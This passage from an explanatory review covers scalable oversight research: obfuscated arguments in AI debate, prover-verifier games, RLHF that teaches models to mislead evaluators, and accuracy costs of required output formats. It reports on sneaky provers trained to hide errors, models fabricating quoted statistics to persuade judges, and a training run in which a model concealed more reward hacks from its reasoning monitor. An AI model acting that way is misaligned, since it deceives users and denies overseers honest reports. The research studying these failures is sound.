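F follows from these two statements, so one of them must be false, but nobody knows which. She splits each of them in two the same way, and keeps going. After ten rounds she has 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false. Each looks 99.9% likely to be true. Her opponent can say that the argument contains a mistake but can't show the judge where it is.

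An honest debater with a long argument for a true claim can end up in the same position when an opponent insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. Random checks barely help the judge tell the two cases apart, because almost every step is true in both. If she checked every step and wrongly rejected only one sound step in a thousand, she would still reject an honest 1,024-step argument 64% of the time.

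Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics problems, and could apparently build such arguments for every problem they were studying. Honest arguments were also long. Two had around 30 statements with less than half of the tree filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step.

One response is to let the opponent attack the argument's overall form by explaining that a mistake in it would be impossible to find. Barnes and Christiano considered this an obvious next step, but worried that an expert's suspicion often comes from long experience with similar problems, which she can't turn into reasons a layperson could check.

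A simpler reply is to write out the whole argument and check every step. This works for short arguments, such as the three-leaf tree for the Eiffel Tower. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that for harder problems, a version people can judge may be far too long for the model to write out, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

### Estimating instead of finding

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes the opponent's job easier by requiring it only to give sensible probabilities, not to find the fault.

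1. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and how these probabilities depend on one another.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

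The prover scores points in proportion to the estimator's error, provided it named the right direction.

Suppose the prover has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither side knows where it is. The estimator can answer that exactly one is false, with a 10% chance for each, so the argument as a whole fails. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the fault again among ten smaller subclaims, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little from obfuscation.

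Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can do this against any dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover does. Completeness is harder to guarantee. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. In symbols, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then

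P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε,

where ρ is a fixed number, preferably a small one.

The honest prover's guaranteed score depends on ρ, the inverse of the fraction of supporting claims that must be wrong to overturn the conclusion. In one example, the claim is that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of them did. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. In a chain of ten steps that must all hold, one error is enough, so ρ is 10. The guaranteed score is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With two levels, this is 1/64 for the drug claim and 1/1,000 for the chain, which would be a very faint signal to train a model on. The protocol rejects a true claim if it has no stable argument.

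Computation also limits the method, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is now the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the method suits arguments that split into only a few parts at a time. The main theorem was wrong in an early version of the paper, and the July 2026 version repairs it with a new definition of stability. The proof assumes that the person judges the last round correctly, so it does not cover final questions that people tend to get wrong.

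### True steps that steer the judge

A judge can accept only accurate steps, reach the right verdict and still form a biased view of the wider situation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. Many pieces of evidence would establish this, and the debater can choose the ones that also suggest maintenance was neglected, even though nobody asked the judge to decide that.

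Holland and colleagues analyze a mathematical version in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and shifts each one slightly, by too little for the opponent to challenge. The shifts hardly affect who wins, but the information they carry adds up over the rounds. A judge who examines one report at a time can't detect them, so the researchers let the opponent challenge the average deviation over many reports. Averaging over 100 reports can expose a steady slant one tenth as large as the smallest one a single check can establish. This works for numbers that lean consistently in one direction, but it wouldn't catch the debater in the bridge example, whose evidence can be exactly right and still be one-sided.

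## Training models to write reasoning that weaker checkers can verify

In debate, the checker relies on an opponent to point out the faulty step. Developers can also train a model to write reasoning whose faults a checker can find alone. Kirchner and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2024 with a *prover-verifier game*, a type of training that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A strong model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the *verifier*, scores them.

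Both models came from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. They worked on grade-school mathematics problems such as this one: Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya. If Aliya is 3, how old is the father? (He is 45.)

The researchers instructed the prover to play one of two roles. In both, it earned rewards for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the solutions had to be right in the *helpful* role and wrong in the *sneaky* role. The sneaky solutions give the verifier practice at catching errors that a capable model was trained to hide, practice that ordinary mistakes wouldn't provide.

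### Two objectives

The verifier gives each solution a score V, which can be any number. It trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. The two scores imply a probability that the right solution is the right one:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(right) − V(wrong))).

Training raises this probability, and a small extra term keeps the scores near zero.

The researchers then train the prover by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The prover writes a batch of solutions to a problem in one role, and the researchers subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score to get a relative score, V′. A solution fits the helpful role if it is right and the sneaky role if it is wrong.

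- If V′ is positive and the solution fits the role, the reward is V′.
- If V′ is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role, the reward is −V′.
- If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

The table shows an invented batch of four solutions and the reward each would earn in either role.

| Solution | V | V′ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
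| Wrong, with a subtle slip | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right but hard to follow | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, with an obvious slip | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

Under this reward, a helpful prover earns less for a correct solution that is hard to follow than for a subtly wrong one that convinces the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues chose to put convincingness first because it made the training work better. When they tried a reward that put correctness first, the sneaky prover quickly settled into a style of its own. A verifier can use that style to recognize which prover wrote a solution, without checking the mathematics.

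By the end of this round, the sneaky prover has learned to write subtle slips. The researchers have it solve a separate set of problems, add its solutions to those from earlier rounds, and train a fresh copy of the verifier on the combined set. The old verifier scored the subtle slip at 2 and the correct but hard-to-follow solution at 1, which gave the correct solution a 27% probability of being the right one of the two. If the new verifier scores similar solutions at 0.5 and 2, that probability rises to 82%. Only the collected solutions carry over from round to round, so a fresh copy of the prover then trains against the new verifier and has to find another way to fool it.

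Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this game reaches a stable outcome exactly when the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts them and rejects every incorrect solution. But the proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and real training might not find the stable outcome. The method therefore doesn't limit how often false claims get through, unlike the protocol that Zhang and colleagues designed for human checkers.

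### Structure without a required format

The helpful prover's solutions became more structured, although the training doesn't impose a format. Before training, its solution to the problem about Shawna went straight to the calculations, with phrases such as "It follows that". After five rounds, it named each quantity before calculating it, restated the relevant fact from the problem, and did one calculation at a time. This is close to an entailment tree written as prose.

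The sneaky prover's errors changed too. In a sample from the first round, it multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In a sample from the third, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. This arithmetic is correct, but the prover used 5 for Aliya's age when she is 3. A reader who checks only the arithmetic will catch the first error but miss the second, which is a misreading of the problem.

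GPT-4's grades for short portions of the wrong solutions fit this pattern. Over the rounds, the average portion became more valid but the worst portion of each solution stayed bad, as the sneaky prover learned to confine its error to one place.

### What people could judge in 45 seconds

To test whether the training also helped people, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They excluded four contractors who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the model.

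One version of the model was trained only to get the right answer. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on solutions from less heavily trained models. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking is most needed.

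Prover-verifier training avoided this loss. Over the training rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster, and by the end they did as well as they had with the starting model's solutions. Matching the starting model is a high standard because it had trained on mathematics written by people and its solutions were already easy to judge.

Training for legibility made the model less accurate, a loss called the legibility tax. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the version trained only for correctness. OpenAI describes this as keeping half of the improvement, which implies that the starting model solved roughly 40%. The size of the tax depends partly on when the researchers stopped each run. They could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to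 read, though they knew of no principled way to choose that point.

The evidence that people can resist deceptive solutions is much weaker. The wrong solutions in the main test were the helpful prover's own mistakes. People judged the sneaky prover's solutions only in an earlier pilot, with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. Their accuracy was fairly high but fell over the rounds. The paper's abstract reports this fall as a result, but its appendix describes the pilot as potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have become tired or picked up habits. The experiment therefore supports a claim about completeness and ordinary mistakes, but provides little evidence about soundness when people face a prover trained to deceive them.

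### The verifier has to be the right size

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training and a weak prover that was hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Stable training |
| Equal | An accurate prover that was hard to follow, and a verifier that didn't become harder to fool |

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't follow the mathematics, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They couldn't rule out that they had chosen poor training settings for verifiers of these sizes. The human judgments for the equal-sized verifier also came from the flawed pilot.

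Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers against each verifier, using three different rewards. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Two of the three still worked until round 4 against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. The researchers acknowledge that these attacks are a limited test, and other methods might have succeeded.

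### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues thought that training for legibility might reduce accuracy less than they had measured, because their model had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested training one model to find answers and another to turn its work into something people can check.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, first trained a *solver* only for correctness and then left it unchanged. A *translator* rewrites the solver's work for a small verifier and must keep the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time on 1,024 test problems. In a "sneaky" role, the translator is given the right answer and argues for a different one.

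| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original method | 22.3% |

The translator lost almost no accuracy, but this is expected because it was instructed to copy another system's answers. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, though they report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

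The 35-point gap between the last two rows probably overstates the tax. Kim and Lee suggest the gap may also arise because the prover in their version of the original method had no room to reason before writing its explanation, while the translator started from a finished solution. Their version also differed from the original in its models, training algorithm and verifier loss. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and the problems were again grade-school mathematics. With an even smaller verifier, legibility improved little.

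One of their samples shows how the translations can go wrong. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, for a total of 168. After eight rounds, the honest translator calculated 42 and 126, then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator calculated the same two numbers and answered 126. The honest translation is short, but it omits the step that shows which answer is right.

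The translator also has to defend the solver's answer when it is wrong, which happens on 43% of problems. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that in these cases the honest translator, like the sneaky one, is trying to trick the verifier. The reward they use in practice is meant to discourage this by turning the relative score into a penalty when the solver is wrong. But a translation that scores below average loses 2 points, while with four translations per problem, an above-average one can't lose more than about 1.7. So the reward still favors a convincing translation of a wrong answer over an unconvincing one, and only the verifier's training counteracts this.

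### When approval is the reward

Most chatbots have learned partly from human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to catch.

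In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with two rewards. One predicted how people had rated arguments about such passages, and the other predicted which chatbot answers people generally prefer. Then 35 freelancers judged the model's answers from before and after training. They could see the passage but had only three minutes per question, too little time for most people to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens.

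The other task was programming. Wen and colleagues found that people tended to test programs with a few simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

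| Task and reward | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the model's correctness. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward. Wen and colleagues had also removed candidate evaluators who seemed to agree with the model blindly, so an unscreened group might have done worse.

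After training, the model's arguments lacked several of the faults that people use to catch errors. One argument from before training, for example, began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Later arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their logical errors were subtler. This is direct evidence that training can remove the contradictions that alerted readers in the experiments with ChatGPT's explanations.

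The model had made up evidence before training too, but after training the made-up evidence was more believable. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics marked as quotations, and the evaluator replied that the statistics showed the answer was correct. An automated check for genuine quotations would catch this, but the model also selected real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, and the check would miss those.

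The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate named parts and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for true correctness. It then misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward had caused most of the misleading answers. But its explanations for the passage questions were generally unconvincing, and people often answered that they weren't sure. This fits Kirchner and colleagues' finding that rewarding a model only for right answers doesn't teach it to explain them.

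The prover-verifier game combines both rewards and keeps updating the verifier. When Kirchner and colleagues dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for its verifier score, the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the resulting solutions usually delayed this collapse in later rounds. In standard RLHF, the model can keep exploiting a weakness in the predictor of human ratings as long as that predictor doesn't change.

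### Penalizing what the model admits

A reward can also make reasoning less informative without making it more persuasive. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) discuss a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Developers monitor this reasoning, which the model produces before its answer, for signs of misbehavior.

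Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model still mentioned most of its hacks, so its reasoning still had some use to a monitor. But counting only the mentions would have made hacking appear to be getting rarer. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The affected run was small and not part of any production model.

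This is a problem of faithfulness, and it gives another reason to separate the solver from the translator. Kirchner and colleagues had already warned that training a model's written reasoning to look good could teach the model to hide its intentions. If developers train only the translator for legibility, that pressure doesn't affect the solver's reasoning, and monitors can still use it.

### What factual claims would require

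Prover-verifier training requires labels that show which answers are right. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final number with the answer key. For factual claims, someone has to establish the truth first. Each question in Wen and colleagues' passage task, for example, needed three to five people working without a time limit. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where labels are too hard or expensive to collect. They hope that legibility learned on labeled problems carries over to unlabeled ones, but they didn't test this.

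Even a correct label is less useful for judging a factual rationale than a mathematical one. Bad reasoning rarely produces the right number, but it often produces the right verdict on a true-or-false claim. Suppose the prover argues that the Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure in 1925 because it held the title from 1889 to 1940. The claim is true, so the helpful prover earns a reward, and the verifier learns to accept a rationale with a false end date. The verifier will then be easier to fool if the prover uses the same date to argue that the tower was still the tallest in 1935. To prevent this, trainers would need labels for premises as well as verdicts.

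Prompting models to act as prover and verifier, without training them, avoids the need for labels. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses a structured format in which the prover gives an answer, a statement, a list of sub-claims and a paragraph of reasoning. The verifier sees these but not the prover's private reasoning. According to the paper, the method has no formal guarantee of soundness or completeness, because the prover may defend a wrong answer persuasively and the verifier may miss a valid objection.

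After each rejection, the prover tries again, taking its earlier failures into account. This can help it correct a mistake, but it also gives the verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer. If a verifier accepted 10% of wrong answers and the prover made five independent wrong attempts, the verifier would accept at least one of them 41% of the time.

The checker also needs access to the relevant facts. A small verifier can learn to redo multiplication and apply that skill to new problems. It might memorize from labeled examples that the tower's record ended in 1930, but that wouldn't help it check a claim about another building.

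*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) lets the verifier answer "don't know", which would suit such cases. It applies prover-verifier games to classification, which means assigning an input to a category. A helpful prover and an adversarial one each show the verifier selected features of the input. The adversary succeeds only if the verifier chooses a wrong category, so a verifier that lacks the information can abstain and remain sound. For factual claims, though, a verifier that can't look anything up might have to abstain on nearly everything.

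The obvious remedy is to give the verifier sources and have the prover quote them. The game would then reward the helpful prover for quoting passages that settle the claim, but it would also reward the sneaky prover for finding true passages that mislead, as Wen and colleagues' model did. To catch this, the verifier would have to run its own searches, which a small model may not be able to do.

Finally, this training would help non-experts only if what helps a small model check a claim also helps a person. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that it did in mathematics, though the result is plausible because small models and people both benefit when a solution shows one calculation at a time. With factual claims, a small model may accept a rationale because it has seen the fact in its training data, and the rationale could then leave out the support that a person needs. Training explanations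 to be faithful, as *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) does for everyday commonsense questions, won't necessarily make them easier to check.

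## What a required format costs in accuracy

Training a model to be legible can make it less accurate, but so can simply asking it to use a format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define this loss as

format tax = (accuracy in free prose) − (accuracy in the required format).

Most experiments measure how much a required format reduces accuracy by having models solve mathematics or logic problems in JSON, a notation of labeled fields that software can read. None of these studies required an entailment tree or a natural-logic proof. The results still matter for those formats, because a tree also has fields that must be filled in a fixed order.

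### Four ways to lose accuracy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. In *constrained decoding*, software blocks each token that would break the required format and rescales the others:

new probability = (old probability) ÷ (total probability of the allowed tokens).

Suppose a model has to judge whether the Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure in 1935, and the format allows only "true" or "false". Without this restriction, the model would start explaining 90% of the time, write "true" 6% of the time and write "false" 4% of the time. When it can't explain, it writes "true" 60% of the time, even if explaining would nearly always have led it to "false".

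The order of the fields can do similar damage. Compare two ways of filling in the same two fields:

```
{"answer": "true",  "reason": "It held the title from 1889 to 1930, so ..."}

{"reason": "It held the title from 1889 to 1930, so ...",  "answer": "false"}
```

In the first template, the model gives its verdict before writing either date. If the verdict is wrong, the model then has to contradict itself or find a reason for the wrong answer. In the second, it can use the dates to choose its verdict. A template with no field for reasons is just as bad. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested models on hard competition mathematics and found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56% to 17% when the template had only an answer field. Adding a reasoning field raised it to 59%.

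A format can also be too restrictive for a model to solve the problem. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove this in *CRANE* for formats that allow only a finite set of outputs, such as yes or no. A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, and a one-token answer leaves no room for intermediate results. For example, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no model of the usual design can determine with a one-token answer whether any given network of one-way links contains a route between two points, but a model that writes out its steps can. The proof doesn't cover formats with a free-text field, but a small vocabulary of steps can cause similar problems. Natural logic, for example, can't express a range of dates.

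Filling in a template also takes up output that the model could have used for reasoning. Fan's most elaborate template took 1,774 characters to describe and had fields for known values, the approach and a check of each step. With this template, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 35 problems that it had solved in free prose, and in 20 of them it had skipped part of the reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured answers were shorter than the free answers to the same questions. Right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most.

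### The dispute over "Let Me Speak Freely?"

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five of the smaller models of the time. Their reasoning tasks were grade-school mathematics, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects as people swap them. They compared the models' answers in free text, under instructions to use JSON, and in "JSON mode", a setting meant to make the output valid JSON.

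| Model and task | Free text | JSON instructions | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, mathematics | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, last letters | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, last letters | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, last letters | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |

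Some of these drops have little to do with JSON itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason every time on the last-letter task in JSON mode. Claude 3 Haiku's math accuracy fell from 86.5% to 23.4% with JSON instructions, but 60% of its JSON answers had formatting errors that stopped a program from reading them.

JSON often helped when the task was to choose from a fixed list. Gemini's accuracy at picking one of 49 diagnoses rose from 41.6% in free text to 84.9% in JSON mode. A verdict on a factual claim is also a choice from a fixed list, though the model may need to reason to get it right.

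The company .txt, which develops software for constrained decoding, published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the free-text and JSON prompts were too different to compare. One JSON-mode prompt told the model "You must use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt also criticized the use of a second model to extract the answers. On one set of recorded free-text answers, accuracy was 35% with a strict text search, 57% with the second model and 61% with Kurt's more flexible search.

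Kurt then wrote better prompts and reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B.

| Task | Without constrained decoding | With constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Swapped objects | 41% | 44% |

This is good evidence that bad prompts caused much of the original drop, but weak evidence that constraints improve reasoning. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so a four-point difference is six answers, and the constrained model could only answer with exactly four capital letters, which rules out some mistakes. Both last-letter scores came from a prompt that asked for JSON, so comparing them shows how blocking tokens affects accuracy, but not how asking for JSON does.

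Later results fall between the two positions. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) calls the reply "very compelling" but still holds that structure can hurt performance. When Tam and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with a newer interface that enforces an exact template, the model scored 3 points lower than with free text in mathematics, 1 point lower on swapped objects and 3 points higher on last letters. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Fan, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

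### Measurements from 2026

Lee and colleagues tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic questions in four formats. They first turned off the private reasoning that many current models do before answering. The table shows the average change in accuracy from free prose, in percentage points, for eight of the models.

| Model | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
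| Qwen3 32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open-weight models lost accuracy, while the three newest closed models lost none when the researchers requested a format without enforcing it. GPT-5.4 Nano did badly when software enforced formats other than JSON. With XML, its math score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

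When the open-weight models could reason privately first, most of the accuracy loss disappeared. Current reasoning models normally do this, so a simple format probably lowers their accuracy only slightly on questions like these.

Researchers still disagree about whether requesting a format or enforcing it lowers accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' tests of open-weight models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it by another 1.6. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) also attribute the loss to the request. When they kept the prompt and format the same, enforcement maintained or improved accuracy. They also prove that blocking tokens can't make the right final answer less likely if the format allows that answer, because rescaling divides its probability by a number no greater than 1.

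But the proof takes the model's reasoning as given, and in the example with "true" and "false", the harm came from blocking that reasoning. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in three models. Requesting JSON had effects ranging from a 5.7-point gain in accuracy to a 3.4-point loss. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Because the effect varies this much between models, a developer has to measure it on the model they plan to use.

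The size of the template matters too. Fan gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 100 mathematics problems with increasingly elaborate templates.

| Template | Haiku's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.0% |
| One field for reasoning | 90.3% |
| A list of steps | 86.0% |
| Full template with nested fields | 55.3% |

Much of the final drop came from a 2,048-token limit, which cut off about half of Haiku's answers in the main experiment. With four times the limit, Haiku scored within 5 points of its free-prose score. Truncation isn't the only cause, because the older GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points without ever reaching the limit. Lee and colleagues' results for newer models are less reassuring because an entailment tree with several levels is closer to the full template than to the simple ones.

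Fan concludes that strong models have enough spare capacity to follow a required format without losing accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with and without the full template. However, two later repeats of the template test gave 60% and 63%, which Fan attributes to changes in the provider's service. If that explanation is wrong, the template can lower Sonnet's accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder test, but the difference was seven problems out of 133 and could be due to chance.

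There is little evidence on questions that depend more on knowledge. In a single run of 100 questions per subject, the full template raised Haiku's accuracy by 15 points in law and lowered it by 13 in physics. Fan suggests the template helped in law by making the model go through the options one by one.

A more basic problem is that enforcing a format can stop a model from looking up facts. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that enforcing a JSON template can block the tokens that open-weight models use to call tools, including search, even though the output still fits the template. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models can also produce a "wrong answer, valid schema". In Lee and colleagues' tests, enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 56% to 92%, but accuracy went from 57% to 56%.

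### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and impose the format later. In CRANE, a method by Banerjee and colleagues, the model writes ordinary prose until it produces a marker such as "<<". The software then enforces the format until the closing marker, after which the model can return to prose. The researchers tested CRANE on word problems whose answers had to be formulas that a program could read.

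| Model | Constrained throughout | Free reasoning | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| QwQ 32B | 38% | 43% | 46% |

When constrained, Qwen wrote about 27 tokens per problem, compared with 159 with CRANE, so it had little room to reason. CRANE's lead over free reasoning comes at least partly from avoiding formatting mistakes. With Qwen, a program could read 94% of CRANE's formulas and 82% of those from free reasoning.

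*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) uses a similar switch. Other methods have the model write a complete draft and then convert it in a second pass. This resembles the translator in prover-verifier games, but without the training. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), this two-pass approach raised a very small model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics in strict JSON from 15% to 39%. Lee and colleagues found that a second pass significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, while roughly doubling the number of tokens.

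These scores measure only whether final answers are correct, but a checker also needs the reasons behind them. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, the converted output has only an answer field. Even when the output includes reasons, a correct answer doesn't show that those reasons match the draft.

By the second pass, the model already has an answer to justify. Suppose its draft reads, "The question seems to expect a yes, and the tower was the tallest for decades, so 1925 is probably right." The second pass could turn this into a sound tree with the dates 1889 and 1930, even though the model didn't use those dates to reach its answer.

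### Making the answer depend on the steps

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether a format could make a model rely more on what it writes. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and compared three methods:

- ordinary step-by-step reasoning
- a series of subquestions and answers in one conversation
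- *factored decomposition*, in which the model answers each subquestion in a separate conversation and then uses the collected answers to decide

For the Eiffel Tower, the subquestions might be when it became the tallest structure and when a taller one opened. A model answering these in a separate conversation doesn't see the original question, so any hint in it about the answer the user wanted can't affect the dates unless a subquestion repeats it.

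The researchers inserted mistakes into the written reasoning to see whether the final answer changed. They also added misleading cues to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and measured how much accuracy fell.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Effect of misleading cues on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions, one conversation | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
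| Subquestions, separate conversations | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

Factored decomposition did best on both tests of faithfulness and lowered accuracy by about 4 points. The question-and-answer format alone (middle row) made answers depend more on the written steps, but misleading cues did more harm than with ordinary reasoning. Factored decomposition protected against those cues by hiding the original question.

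Even with factored decomposition, two thirds of the answers stayed the same after a mistake was inserted into the reasoning. Some of those mistakes may not have mattered to the answer, but in other cases the model probably didn't use its written steps to reach the answer. The model dates from 2023, and both the gain in faithfulness and the loss of accuracy could be quite different for current reasoning models.

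### When a checker needs faithfulness

With looser arguments, writing the reasons afterwards can make the truth harder to judge, because a model that has already settled on a verdict may choose the facts that favor it. Suppose its draft on the 1935 claim mentions the Chrysler Building and wrongly dismisses it, while the formatted version lists only the tower's height and fame. The checker would find nothing false in the formatted version, but only the draft would name the building she needed to look up. Developers who convert reasoning into a format should let the checker see the draft as well.

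The draft is less useful if she wants to know what drove the answer, because even a model's private reasoning doesn't always include this. In the Google training run with the accidental penalty, for example, the private reasoning omitted many of the model's reward hacks, though these were training shortcuts, not factual claims.

A sound rationale also doesn't show how the model will answer the next question. To find out whether a hint influenced the model, the checker can compare its answers with and without the hint, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did. If the model accepts the 1935 claim only when the question suggests that the answer is yes, she knows not to ask it leading questions, whatever reasons it gives.
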